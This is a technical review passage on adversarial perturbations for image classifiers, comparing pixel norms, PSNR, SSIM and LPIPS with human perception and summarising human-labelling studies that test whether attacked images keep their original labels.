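
FGSM changes every value by ε, so its PSNR equals the minimum, apart from the effect of clipping. Random noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has a typical MSE of ε²/3, so its PSNR is 4.8 dB higher. PGD usually falls between the two. The bound also helps check published figures. If a paper reports 27 dB for an attack at 8/255, either the attack exceeded its budget or someone computed the PSNR on the wrong scale.

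For images of the same size, PSNR is the L2 length of the perturbation on a logarithmic scale, so reporting both adds no information. PSNR also shares L2's limitations, such as ignoring how the change is distributed across the image. If an attacker turns a single black pixel in a CIFAR-10 image white, three of the 3,072 values change from 0 to 1, so the MSE is 1/1,024 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. FGSM at 8/255 gives the same PSNR, although it adds faint grain to the whole image rather than a single white dot.

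### Patterns with the same norm

The same problem arises when every pixel changes by the same amount. Adding 8 grey levels to every value makes a photograph slightly brighter. Adding 8 levels to one pixel and subtracting 8 from the next, in a checkerboard, keeps the average brightness the same but covers the picture with fine grain. If no values are clipped, the two perturbations have equal L0, L2 and L-infinity norms and equal PSNR. Someone who sees only the brighter photograph has no reason to suspect a change, but the grain may be obvious in a clear sky.

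The same noise would be harder to see in grass or fur than in clear sky, because neighbouring pixels there already differ by many levels and hide a small extra difference. Vision scientists call this masking. A pixel norm ignores masking, so the same amount of noise uses up as much of the perturbation budget in the grass as in the sky.

Visibility also depends on how fine the pattern is at the eye, measured in cycles per degree of visual angle, where one cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe. People are most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree. They need more contrast to see coarser or finer ones, and above roughly 60 cycles per degree they see only an even grey. The contrast sensitivity function describes this relation.

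The display and the viewing distance therefore matter as much as the file. On a monitor with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 50 cm, one degree of vision covers 8.7 mm, or 35 pixels, so one-pixel stripes have about 17 cycles per degree. From a metre away they have 35 and are much harder to see. Enlarging the image four times at 50 cm lowers the stripes to about 4 cycles per degree, close to the eye's peak sensitivity. Papers usually print 32×32 thumbnails at many times their natural size, so an 8/255 perturbation that is easy to see in a figure can be hard to see on a screen at natural size.

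Norms can also be far too strict. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift may produce a very large norm even though people can hardly detect it. In the extreme case, moving a picture of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full range and lowers the PSNR to 0 dB, but the picture still shows the same stripes.

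### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM), published in 2004, is the most common attempt to do better with a fixed formula. It compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. appliedAI, a German AI institute, gives the formula for one window in an article on comparing attacks:

SSIM(x, x′) = [ (2μμ′ + C₁)(2σₓₓ′ + C₂) ] / [ (μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂) ]

Here μ and μ′ are the mean values in the two windows, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and σₓₓ′ is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns match. C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values from 0 to 1. Identical windows score 1.

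Unlike a norm, SSIM distinguishes the brightness shift from the checkerboard. On a flat mid-grey window, raising every value by 8/255 changes only the mean, and the score is 0.998. The checkerboard leaves the mean unchanged but raises the variance from zero to (8/255)², about 0.00098, so the score falls to 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00098), or 0.48. If the window contains texture with a standard deviation of 51 grey levels, the same checkerboard scores 0.99. SSIM therefore includes a crude form of masking, though the standard version does not account for viewing distance.

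This example also shows that a perturbation budget guarantees little about SSIM. A perturbation with a budget of 8/255 can't lower the PSNR below 30.1 dB, but it can lower the SSIM of a flat image below 0.5.

### What viewers notice

If a norm matched human vision, all the perturbations that people can only just notice on a given photograph would have the same norm. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested this prediction for every norm of the form

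‖δ‖ₚ = ( |δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ )^(1/p)

The Lp family of distances includes L2 at p = 2 and approaches L-infinity as p grows. Sen and colleagues prepared ten patterns of change for each of three 299×299 ImageNet photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat). Two of the patterns were FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the other eight were artificial, ranging from changing a single red value to changing the whole image. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the pattern step by step and stopped when they first noticed a difference. They could step back to the original at any time. The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

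Participants noticed the PGD pattern on the macaw image at a median L2 length of 1,049 grey levels. The median was about four times as large, at 4,402, for a smooth pattern that moved every value towards mid-grey by an equal amount. Spread over the image's 268,203 values, these lengths correspond to typical changes of 2.0 and 8.5 levels per value, or PSNRs of 42.0 and 29.5 dB.

Another test ruled out all the norms together. If a pattern changes s values by a levels each, its norm is a × s^(1/p). If a norm predicted what people notice, two patterns that change the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. In the cat image, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 levels, but at 37 when the 288 values were around the eyes. In the panda image, the medians were 57.5 levels for 288 red values in separate pixels and 31 for 96 pixels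 altered in all three colours, which is also 288 values. No value of p can account for either gap. Sen and colleagues think people look at the eyes first, though clustering and masking may also have contributed.

They also found a case where a smaller change was more visible. Participants noticed a change to a 101×101 square on the panda at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the whole image only at 9.5, even though the whole image has almost nine times as many values. They may have noticed the edge of the square. SSIM, earth mover's distance (the cost of turning one set of pixel values into the other) and distances between a neural network's internal features failed their own versions of the test. The norm with p = 3 varied least at the point of detection, but it still varied considerably.

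The sample is only three photographs, and real attacks don't produce patterns like a square drawn on a photo of a panda. These artificial patterns are still fair evidence against the claim that every perturbation within the budget is invisible, because that claim covers them too.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked how closely existing measures track people's ratings of actual attacks. They ran six attacks at five strengths on twelve ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people rated each one beside its original, from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). The viewing conditions were unusually well controlled, with mid-grey laboratory walls, controlled lighting and a viewing distance of about seven times the picture height.

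| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 |

MAD ("most apparent distortion"), which models contrast sensitivity and masking, ranked first of the eighteen measures. Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that perceptual measures should replace them. Their results support this for L-infinity but hardly for L2, which tied with PSNR for second place, as it had to because all the images were the same size. L-infinity probably did badly because the experiment pooled attacks that spread the change evenly with attacks that concentrate it, and two images can have the same largest change but very different total changes.

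The high correlations are consistent with Sen and colleagues' findings. The perturbations ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure that grows with the strength of an attack will correlate well over so wide a range. Sen and colleagues held visibility constant and found that the measures still varied. Their experiment is more relevant to choosing a budget near the limit of visibility.

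In a much larger study, *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) collected 39,680 ratings from 775 people who compared face images with their altered versions. Perturbations computed for individual images got lower ratings than a universal perturbation, which an attacker computes once and adds to every image. The paper attributes the lower ratings to local, dense distortions that the root-mean-square error does not reflect.

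*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on the usual budgets. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second, and were asked whether the two images were the same. With ImageNet photographs under an L-infinity attack, they answered "different" for 7% of pairs at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also gave that answer for 4.1% of identical pairs. Most people therefore noticed no change at 4/255 in a brief comparison, but at 8/255 the change was perceptible in a good share of images.

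People can notice even a 4/255 change when they inspect the images more closely. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda at an average change of about 4 levels. Participants could flip directly between versions, and the flicker probably helped, a cue that the blank screen removes. Anyone who claims a perturbation is invisible should therefore state how people viewed the images. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed their perturbations against adversarially trained models, and perturbations against ordinary models may look different.

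### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network. Despite the name, it is a distance, so 0 means no difference. The procedure is:

1. Run both images through a trained classifier, often AlexNet, and record the output of several layers. Each layer produces a grid of locations with a list of numbers, called channels, at each location.
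2. Scale the list at every location to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, then square and add the results.
4. Average over the locations in each layer and add up the layers.

As a formula,

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ over locations ‖ wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ′ₗ) ‖₂²

where Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the grid in layer l, ŷₗ and ŷ′ₗ are the scaled lists for the two images, and ⊙ multiplies them by the weights channel by channel.

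Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to BAPPS, a set of human judgements. For each judgement, a viewer sees a 64×64 patch with two distorted versions and picks the one closer to the original. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) explains that if 80% of viewers pick the first version, a metric scores 0.8 for picking it too and 0.2 for picking the other. A randomly chosen person would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average, so a metric can outscore a typical person by always picking the version the majority chose.

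Features from ImageNet classifiers beat the rule-based measures on this test and come close to human performance even without fitted weights, according to *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (2023). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites results suggesting that more accurate classifiers can make worse metrics. In the viewing study by Laidlaw and colleagues, AlexNet, a 2012 design, tracked visibility best. The correlation was 0.94, but it was between averages for each attack and strength, so it is weaker evidence about individual images.

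Picking the closer of two distorted patches is also a different task from noticing whether anything has changed. A second part of BAPPS covers the latter, and is more useful for setting a limit on visibility. People briefly see a patch and a barely distorted copy and judge whether they are the same, according to *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022).

LPIPS values from different papers may not be comparable. The attack paper *GreedyPixel* (2025) writes the formula with a single weight per layer, while Laidlaw and colleagues omit the weights and take a square root at the end. The choice of network also changes the scale, so an LPIPS limit of 0.5 means little unless the paper states the network and the version of the formula.

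### A perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the pixel norm in the attack problem with LPIPS. Let φ(x) be the list of all the scaled layer outputs for image x, with each layer divided by √(HₗWₗ). The attacker may then use any image x′ that satisfies

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

The neural perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues allows a shift, a change of colour or a patch of noise, provided the network's features stay close to those of the original. They use it to approximate the set of all changes that people can't see.

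Finding the worst image in this set is harder than under a pixel norm, because a step of fixed length in pixels can change LPIPS a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Their first attack, perceptual PGD, corrects for this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixel values, so that ‖Jδ‖₂ approximates the LPIPS distance of a small step δ. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of a given LPIPS size points along

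(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

The inverse makes the step longer in directions where the features barely change. If φ were the list of pixel values, J would be the identity and the formula would give the ordinary L2 step. For a 224×224 photograph, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, so the attack approximates the step with five rounds of an iterative solver instead of building the matrix. It then moves the image back within the limit if necessary.

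The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead. It maximises

M(x′) − λ · max( 0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ − ε )

where M is the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one, much as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The penalty is zero inside the limit. The search starts with λ at 0.01, multiplies it by ten whenever the result falls outside, and tries at most five values before projecting the image back.

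The next table gives each attack's visibility and success on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 of its 1,000 classes. Success is the error rate of a model trained to resist that type of attack.

| Attack and limit | Viewers answering "different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 39% | 55.7% |
| Perceptual PGD, 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

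Perceptual PGD was less visible than the L-infinity attack at 4/255 and succeeded much more often. So a model that resists most small-norm attacks can still fail on images that viewers find just as hard to tell from the originals.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a model on images produced by a faster version of LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PAT against five attacks not used in training: L-infinity, L2, recolouring, small spatial distortions and changes to the data in a JPEG file. In the fourth column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all five attacks.

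| Training method | Unaltered images | L-infinity 4/255 | All five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT is clearly the best defence against an unknown attack, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and under the usual budget. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10, where the most broadly robust PAT model scored 28.7% at 8/255, against 49.0% for ordinary L-infinity training. Neither PAT model is robust under the threat model that motivated it. LPA reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet-100 model to 2.4% and that of the CIFAR-10 model to 9.8%.

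### When the attack fools the metric

LPA may also succeed because some of its images are visibly altered in ways that LPIPS doesn't capture. The viewing study provides some evidence for this. Both LPA and perceptual PGD were limited to 0.5 on the same AlexNet-based distance, but participants noticed changes in 27% of LPA's pairs and 9% of perceptual PGD's. Perceptual PGD used less of its allowance, which may explain some of the gap. But an attack that optimizes heavily within a learned distance also tends to find images where that distance doesn't match human vision. Pixel norms have mismatches with human vision too, but theirs are easy to describe.

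An attack can distort LPIPS scores even when it doesn't target LPIPS. appliedAI used PGD to compute perturbations against a VGG network, an older type of classifier, and made controls by adding the perturbation for one image to a different image. The controls looked similar to the adversarial images but mostly left the classifier's label unchanged. When LPIPS also used a VGG network, it generally gave the adversarial images higher distances than the controls, and the two sets of scores differed by 0.181 on average. With AlexNet, the difference was only 0.005. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of the problem by computing LPIPS with a different network from the target, at least for L-infinity attacks. For attacks that move brightness between neighbouring pixels, the scores differed with the other networks as well, and appliedAI concluded that comparing types of attack still requires human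 surveys.

Newer metrics are more accurate but just as fragile. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked them by perturbing the reference image in a forced-choice test, within 4/255, to make the metric pick the wrong alternative. Besides BAPPS, they used NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects. DreamSim, which combines three large vision networks, scored best on NIGHTS before the attack.

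| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS (adversarially trained LPIPS) | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, and the metric is the similarity between its embeddings of two images. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it improved both scores. Croce and colleagues suggest that it suppresses features that mean nothing to people. The result on BAPPS is much weaker, perhaps because its two alternatives are often almost equally close to the reference, so a small perturbation reverses their order.

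The weakness matters wherever software relies on similarity to known images. Croce and colleagues built a filter that gives a picture the label of its nearest match in a labelled collection. When the filter used DreamSim, an attack at 8/255 cut the share of pornographic images it caught from 95.6% to 5.4%. With a version of CLIP adversarially trained by another method, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

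A high score on NIGHTS, though, is weak evidence that a metric measures fidelity well. NIGHTS tests whether a metric detects changes such as a dog turning its head, while someone evaluating an additive-noise attack needs to detect changes such as grain in the sky. BAPPS is closer to that purpose, but the robust metrics are far from reliable on it.

*Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) computes distance with a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images. It also uses BAPPS as a test. Since this distance depends on a neural network too, anyone using it as a budget should first attack it as Croce and colleagues attacked DreamSim, and should still cap the pixel norm.

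## Checking that people still give the original label

The most direct way to find out whether an attacked image still fits its label is to ask people who haven't seen the original what the image shows. Their answers depend heavily on where the perturbation came from. In one experiment, people gave the original label 97% of the time for one set of altered digits and 3% of the time for another, although both sets changed less than 5% of the pixels on average. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the perturbation's norm whether the label still fits, and sometimes has to ask people.

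### Designing a label test

Someone who has just seen a clear picture of a horse may still see a horse in the attacked version. To avoid this, Sharif and colleagues divided 399 online participants into separate groups, which saw only unaltered images, only attacked images or only images altered to mislead people. Two versions of a picture can't look alike if two groups disagree about what it shows. If they agree, the label has probably survived, though people may still notice the change.

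The participants also need to know the classes. Many ImageNet classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", are too specific for most people to name. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) merged some of these into six broad classes, such as dog and spider, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Broad classes make the answers more reliable, but they also make the test more lenient, because an attack that turns one breed of dog into another would pass.

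The list of possible answers can also change the result. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could reliably predict the labels that machines give to adversarial images, even when the images looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, ran five experiments and found that agreement between people and machines depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for these factors. They suspect that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Both papers are about predicting a machine's answer, but a label test with a short list of answers encourages the same kind of guessing. Offering every class in the dataset and a "none of these" option is safer.

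Viewing time should normally be unlimited, because the evaluator wants to know what the picture shows rather than what people can catch at a glance. People make errors at short exposures even on unaltered images, so a mistake after a twentieth of a second is poor evidence that the label is wrong. Short exposures are useful for detecting a weak influence on perception.

The evaluator then has to turn several answers into one label. Suppose the original label is "dog", and six out of ten people call the image a dog while four call it a cat. Under a majority rule, the label is "dog". If the evaluator averages accuracy, the image scores 0.6. If at least 70% must agree, the image has no label. The threshold should make the evaluator's own claim harder to establish. An evaluator who claims that an attack preserves labels should require 70% agreement on the original label, and one who claims that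 it changes them should require 70% agreement on a new label.

The test should also include unaltered images, because people mislabel some of those too, and only the further drop in accuracy on attacked images is attributable to the attack. A small sample can also miss changed labels. If people keep the original label for all of 100 randomly chosen images, the true share of changed labels could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

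### A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues cite earlier work on small rotations and shifts as evidence that two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is not small. In two 32×32 examples, a network classifies a slightly rotated and shifted dog as a cat and a similarly transformed horse as a truck, though a person still sees a dog and a horse. The transformations changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image, and the L2 distance from the original was at least 15.8, more than thirty times the usual limit of 0.5.

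They tested sufficiency with three experiments, one for each norm. Each participant labelled 25 images by choosing from ten classes and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The attacks targeted the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues published. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Attacked | Altered to mislead people |
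|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last column needs careful reading because its images did not come from ordinary attacks. For L0, a team member edited 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output, trying to fool both the network and people with as few changed pixels as possible. For the other two norms, the researchers used an attack that deliberately lowered the structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. The images therefore show what a budget permits rather than what a robustness test normally contains.

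The budgets for colour images were also large. An L2 length of 6 is twelve times today's usual 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an L-infinity cap of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no accepted limit in the literature. They acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people, although lower limits might also stop the attacks from fooling the network.

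This defence doesn't work for the digits. The hand-edited images changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, about 35 out of 784, while the automated attack changed 4.90%. So an L0 budget large enough to allow that attack also allows digits that nearly everyone misreads. People were also confident in their wrong answers, with an average rating of 4.19, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits. When Sharif and colleagues took the majority answer for each image, none of the misleading digits kept its original label.

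The middle column is more relevant to an ordinary evaluation. At L-infinity 0.1, accuracy fell from 91% to 79%, a statistically significant drop, even though the researchers had adjusted the attack to keep SSIM high, which standard attacks don't do. At L0 and L2, accuracy either didn't drop or dropped too little to distinguish from chance.

### Invariance examples

A standard attack searches for a change that alters the model's label, on the assumption that people would still give the original one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched instead for invariance examples, which are images within the budget that people give a new label while the model keeps the old one. Robust accuracy counts the model's label on such an image as correct, although it is wrong.

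To make these examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues started with an MNIST digit, such as an 8, and looked for a training image of another class that nearly matched it. They could rotate the training image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, and change its slant and size. Under L-infinity, they then moved the pixels of the 8 towards the matched digit as far as the budget allowed. Under L0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried to copy only the clusters that mattered. A typical successful L0 example changed 25 pixels.

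One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An example counted as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Change to the digit | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
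| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% of them agreed on the other two. The changes in label therefore came from the perturbations rather than from careless labelling.

A deliberate search within the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 changed the label people gave to at least a fifth of the digits. As a result, models that score well on the usual test can do very badly on such digits. The next table compares models' robust accuracy at 0.3, measured against the original labels, with their agreement with people on the automatically generated examples that people relabelled.

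| Model | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that Schott and colleagues published in 2019. The right-hand column is based on only about 21 digits, so the exact percentages mean little, but the order is the reverse of the usual ranking. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models at budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found the same trend, with the models' labels matching people's less often on invariance examples as the training budget increased.

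The clearest case is a model with a valid mathematical proof that it gives the correct test label to at least 87% of MNIST images under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction puts this at 60%). On the hand-made examples it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. For the images the proof covers, the model's label stays the same under any perturbation within the limit, so the model is wrong whenever such a perturbation changes the correct label.

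MNIST makes it unusually easy for a model to learn to ignore changes that people can read, because nearly every pixel is either black or white. A change of at most 0.4 can't move a black pixel past the halfway point, so a model that first rounds every value to 0 or 1 removes the entire perturbation. A person still sees a grey stroke and reads it as part of the digit. The test set contains hardly any digits drawn in grey strokes, so the problem doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy.

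Training on rotated and shifted digits helped somewhat, but models trained this way against large perturbations still matched people's labels less often than an undefended model did. These percentages don't apply to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because photographs have many intermediate pixel values and no existing model resists comparably large changes to them. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict to appear on those datasets once models become robust enough.

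### Why a better distance does not remove the problem

The obvious response is to replace the norm with a distance that matches human labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

whenever people give x and x₁ the same label and give x₂ a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof is short and works in both directions:

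1. Given an aligned distance, store one example of each class. To label a new image, find the nearest stored example. The example with the correct label must be closer than all the others, so the answer is always right.
2. Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

An evaluator who had such a distance would already have solved the problem the model is trying to solve. This is a good reason not to expect any fixed formula or learned similarity metric to replace human labels completely.

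A robustness test needs much less than alignment, which requires every picture of a dog, in any pose or colour, to be closer to a given picture of a dog than any picture of a cat is. For the test, a budget is safe for an image x if it is below ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that makes people give x a different label. The lemma doesn't rule out a useful budget that is below ε*(x) for almost every image in a test set. With such a budget, the evaluator leaves out many harmless changes, such as shifts, but never penalizes a model for a sensible answer on those images. In Sharif's terms, staying within the budget is sufficient but not necessary for people to keep the original label.

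Nobody can compute ε*(x). Finding a relabelled image at distance 0.4 shows that ε*(x) is at most 0.4, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is higher. For example, on MNIST at distance 0.4, an automated search changed 37% of labels, while a patient human editor changed 88%.

Photographs with small objects can have a low ε*(x) in L2. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another. The perturbations had L2 lengths of 19 and 22. If the pictures were 224×224, which the paper doesn't state, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 would permit an L2 length of up to 24.3.

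Even then, it would not follow that a 16/255 attack could add a pineapple. An L2 length of 19 is enough to change every value in a 37×37 patch by 0.3, or about 77 grey levels, while the L-infinity cap limits each change to 16. The example shows the risk of large L2 budgets, which let the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation on one small object. For L-infinity, Tramèr and colleagues cite a different case, in which a 16/255 perturbation made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. "Shower curtain" is an ImageNet class, so it is hard to call that answer simply wrong.

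### Invalid images in the standard CIFAR-10 test

Hand-made digits and pasted fruit are examples of changes that fit within a perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether an ordinary evaluation produces such images without anyone designing them. They had people label the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model at 8/255.

The panel consisted of three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. The three people worked from home over several days, without a time limit, and gave each image one of the ten labels and a confidence of "low" or "high". Afterwards they labelled the unaltered versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The panel found 1,902 images valid and 727 invalid.

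For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive because they show a clear object of the wrong class, such as a horse that has become a dog. The others were ambiguous and showed nothing that people could easily identify.

The 727 images make up 7.3% of the full test set and more than a quarter of the model's recorded errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, but most of its errors remained.

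They also estimate that human accuracy on the whole attacked test set averages 90.46%. They assume that people would label all the other 7,371 images correctly, which is generous because participants in Sharif's experiments got only 91% to 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. On the 2,629 images that people labelled, the estimate implies an average human accuracy of about 64%, and GPT-4 scored 44%.

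Several features of the study affect how far to trust the 727. The rule is lenient, since if all four labellers guessed at random, about 5% of images would still get two correct answers and count as valid. But the team members mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so some of the "invalid" images may have been unclear from the start. Three colleagues are also not a representative sample of people. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small, and they put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

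The study can't detect invariance examples, because the panel saw only images that had fooled the model. If the attack changed a cat into something like a dog and the model still answered "cat", the benchmark counted the answer as correct and nobody checked the image. An evaluator with the budget for a label test should also include a sample of attacked images that didn't fool the model.

The count is also specific to one model. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every network it tests, so an image that became invalid in this evaluation may remain clear in another. A fixed list of excluded images would be unfair to some models, so the panel would have to label the attacked images for each model separately.

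### Perturbations that shift people's choices

The evaluator needs to know which perturbations, if any, change what people see. Three groups of experiments on larger photographs suggest that this depends at least as much on the model under attack as on the perturbation budget.

Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each with an extra layer imitating the blur of the human eye. The perturbations had an L-infinity size of 32/255, large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). A burst of random patterns then cut off further visual processing, and the participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

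A perturbation can cause errors simply by making a picture harder to see. To control for this, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture. People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" at 40/255. They picked the targeted class more often than chance.

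Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class, so they describe the brief viewers as fooled and don't claim to have changed the label. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later study by an overlapping team, includes an untimed version with cats and dogs at 32/255. Fifty people made errors on 13.5% of the pictures with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The perturbations therefore have a small effect without a time limit, some of which may come from noise covering important parts of the animal.

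Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a particular class. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. Even at 2/255, people chose the version that the networks predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was statistically reliable with about 390 participants. A network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

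The viewers had to choose between two omelettes, and they could slightly prefer one even if everyone would call both omelettes, so the 2% is not a rate of changed labels. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to label single images directly, participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

The results differ when the perturbation comes from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ResNet-50 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. Online participants saw a 224×224 photograph for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and picked one of nine animal classes. The largest perturbations had an L2 norm of 30.

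Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When these perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no effect. Adversarial training therefore gave the perturbations a structure that people could recognise.

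Short viewing times probably don't explain the result, because the disruption was about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Bartoldson's panel, which had no time limit, also mislabeled many images computed against a robust network.

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "low-norm", meaning that random noise of the same length doesn't affect people's answers, but they are large by the standards of a robustness test. An L2 length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 grey levels per value, and is nearly five times the greatest length possible under a limit of 4/255 per value. Still, the source of the perturbation made a bigger difference than its size. In the untimed cat-and-dog test, perturbations could change each value by up to 32 levels, and over 86% of answers were correct.

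### When the label is safe

The original label is safest when people can't see the change, as was mostly the case at 4/255 in the viewing study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Even when the change is visible, people usually still give a photograph its original label at 16/255 if the perturbation was computed on an ordinary network, judging by the direct labelling in Veerabadran's study. In either case, an evaluator can reasonably rely on the original labels after checking a modest random sample.

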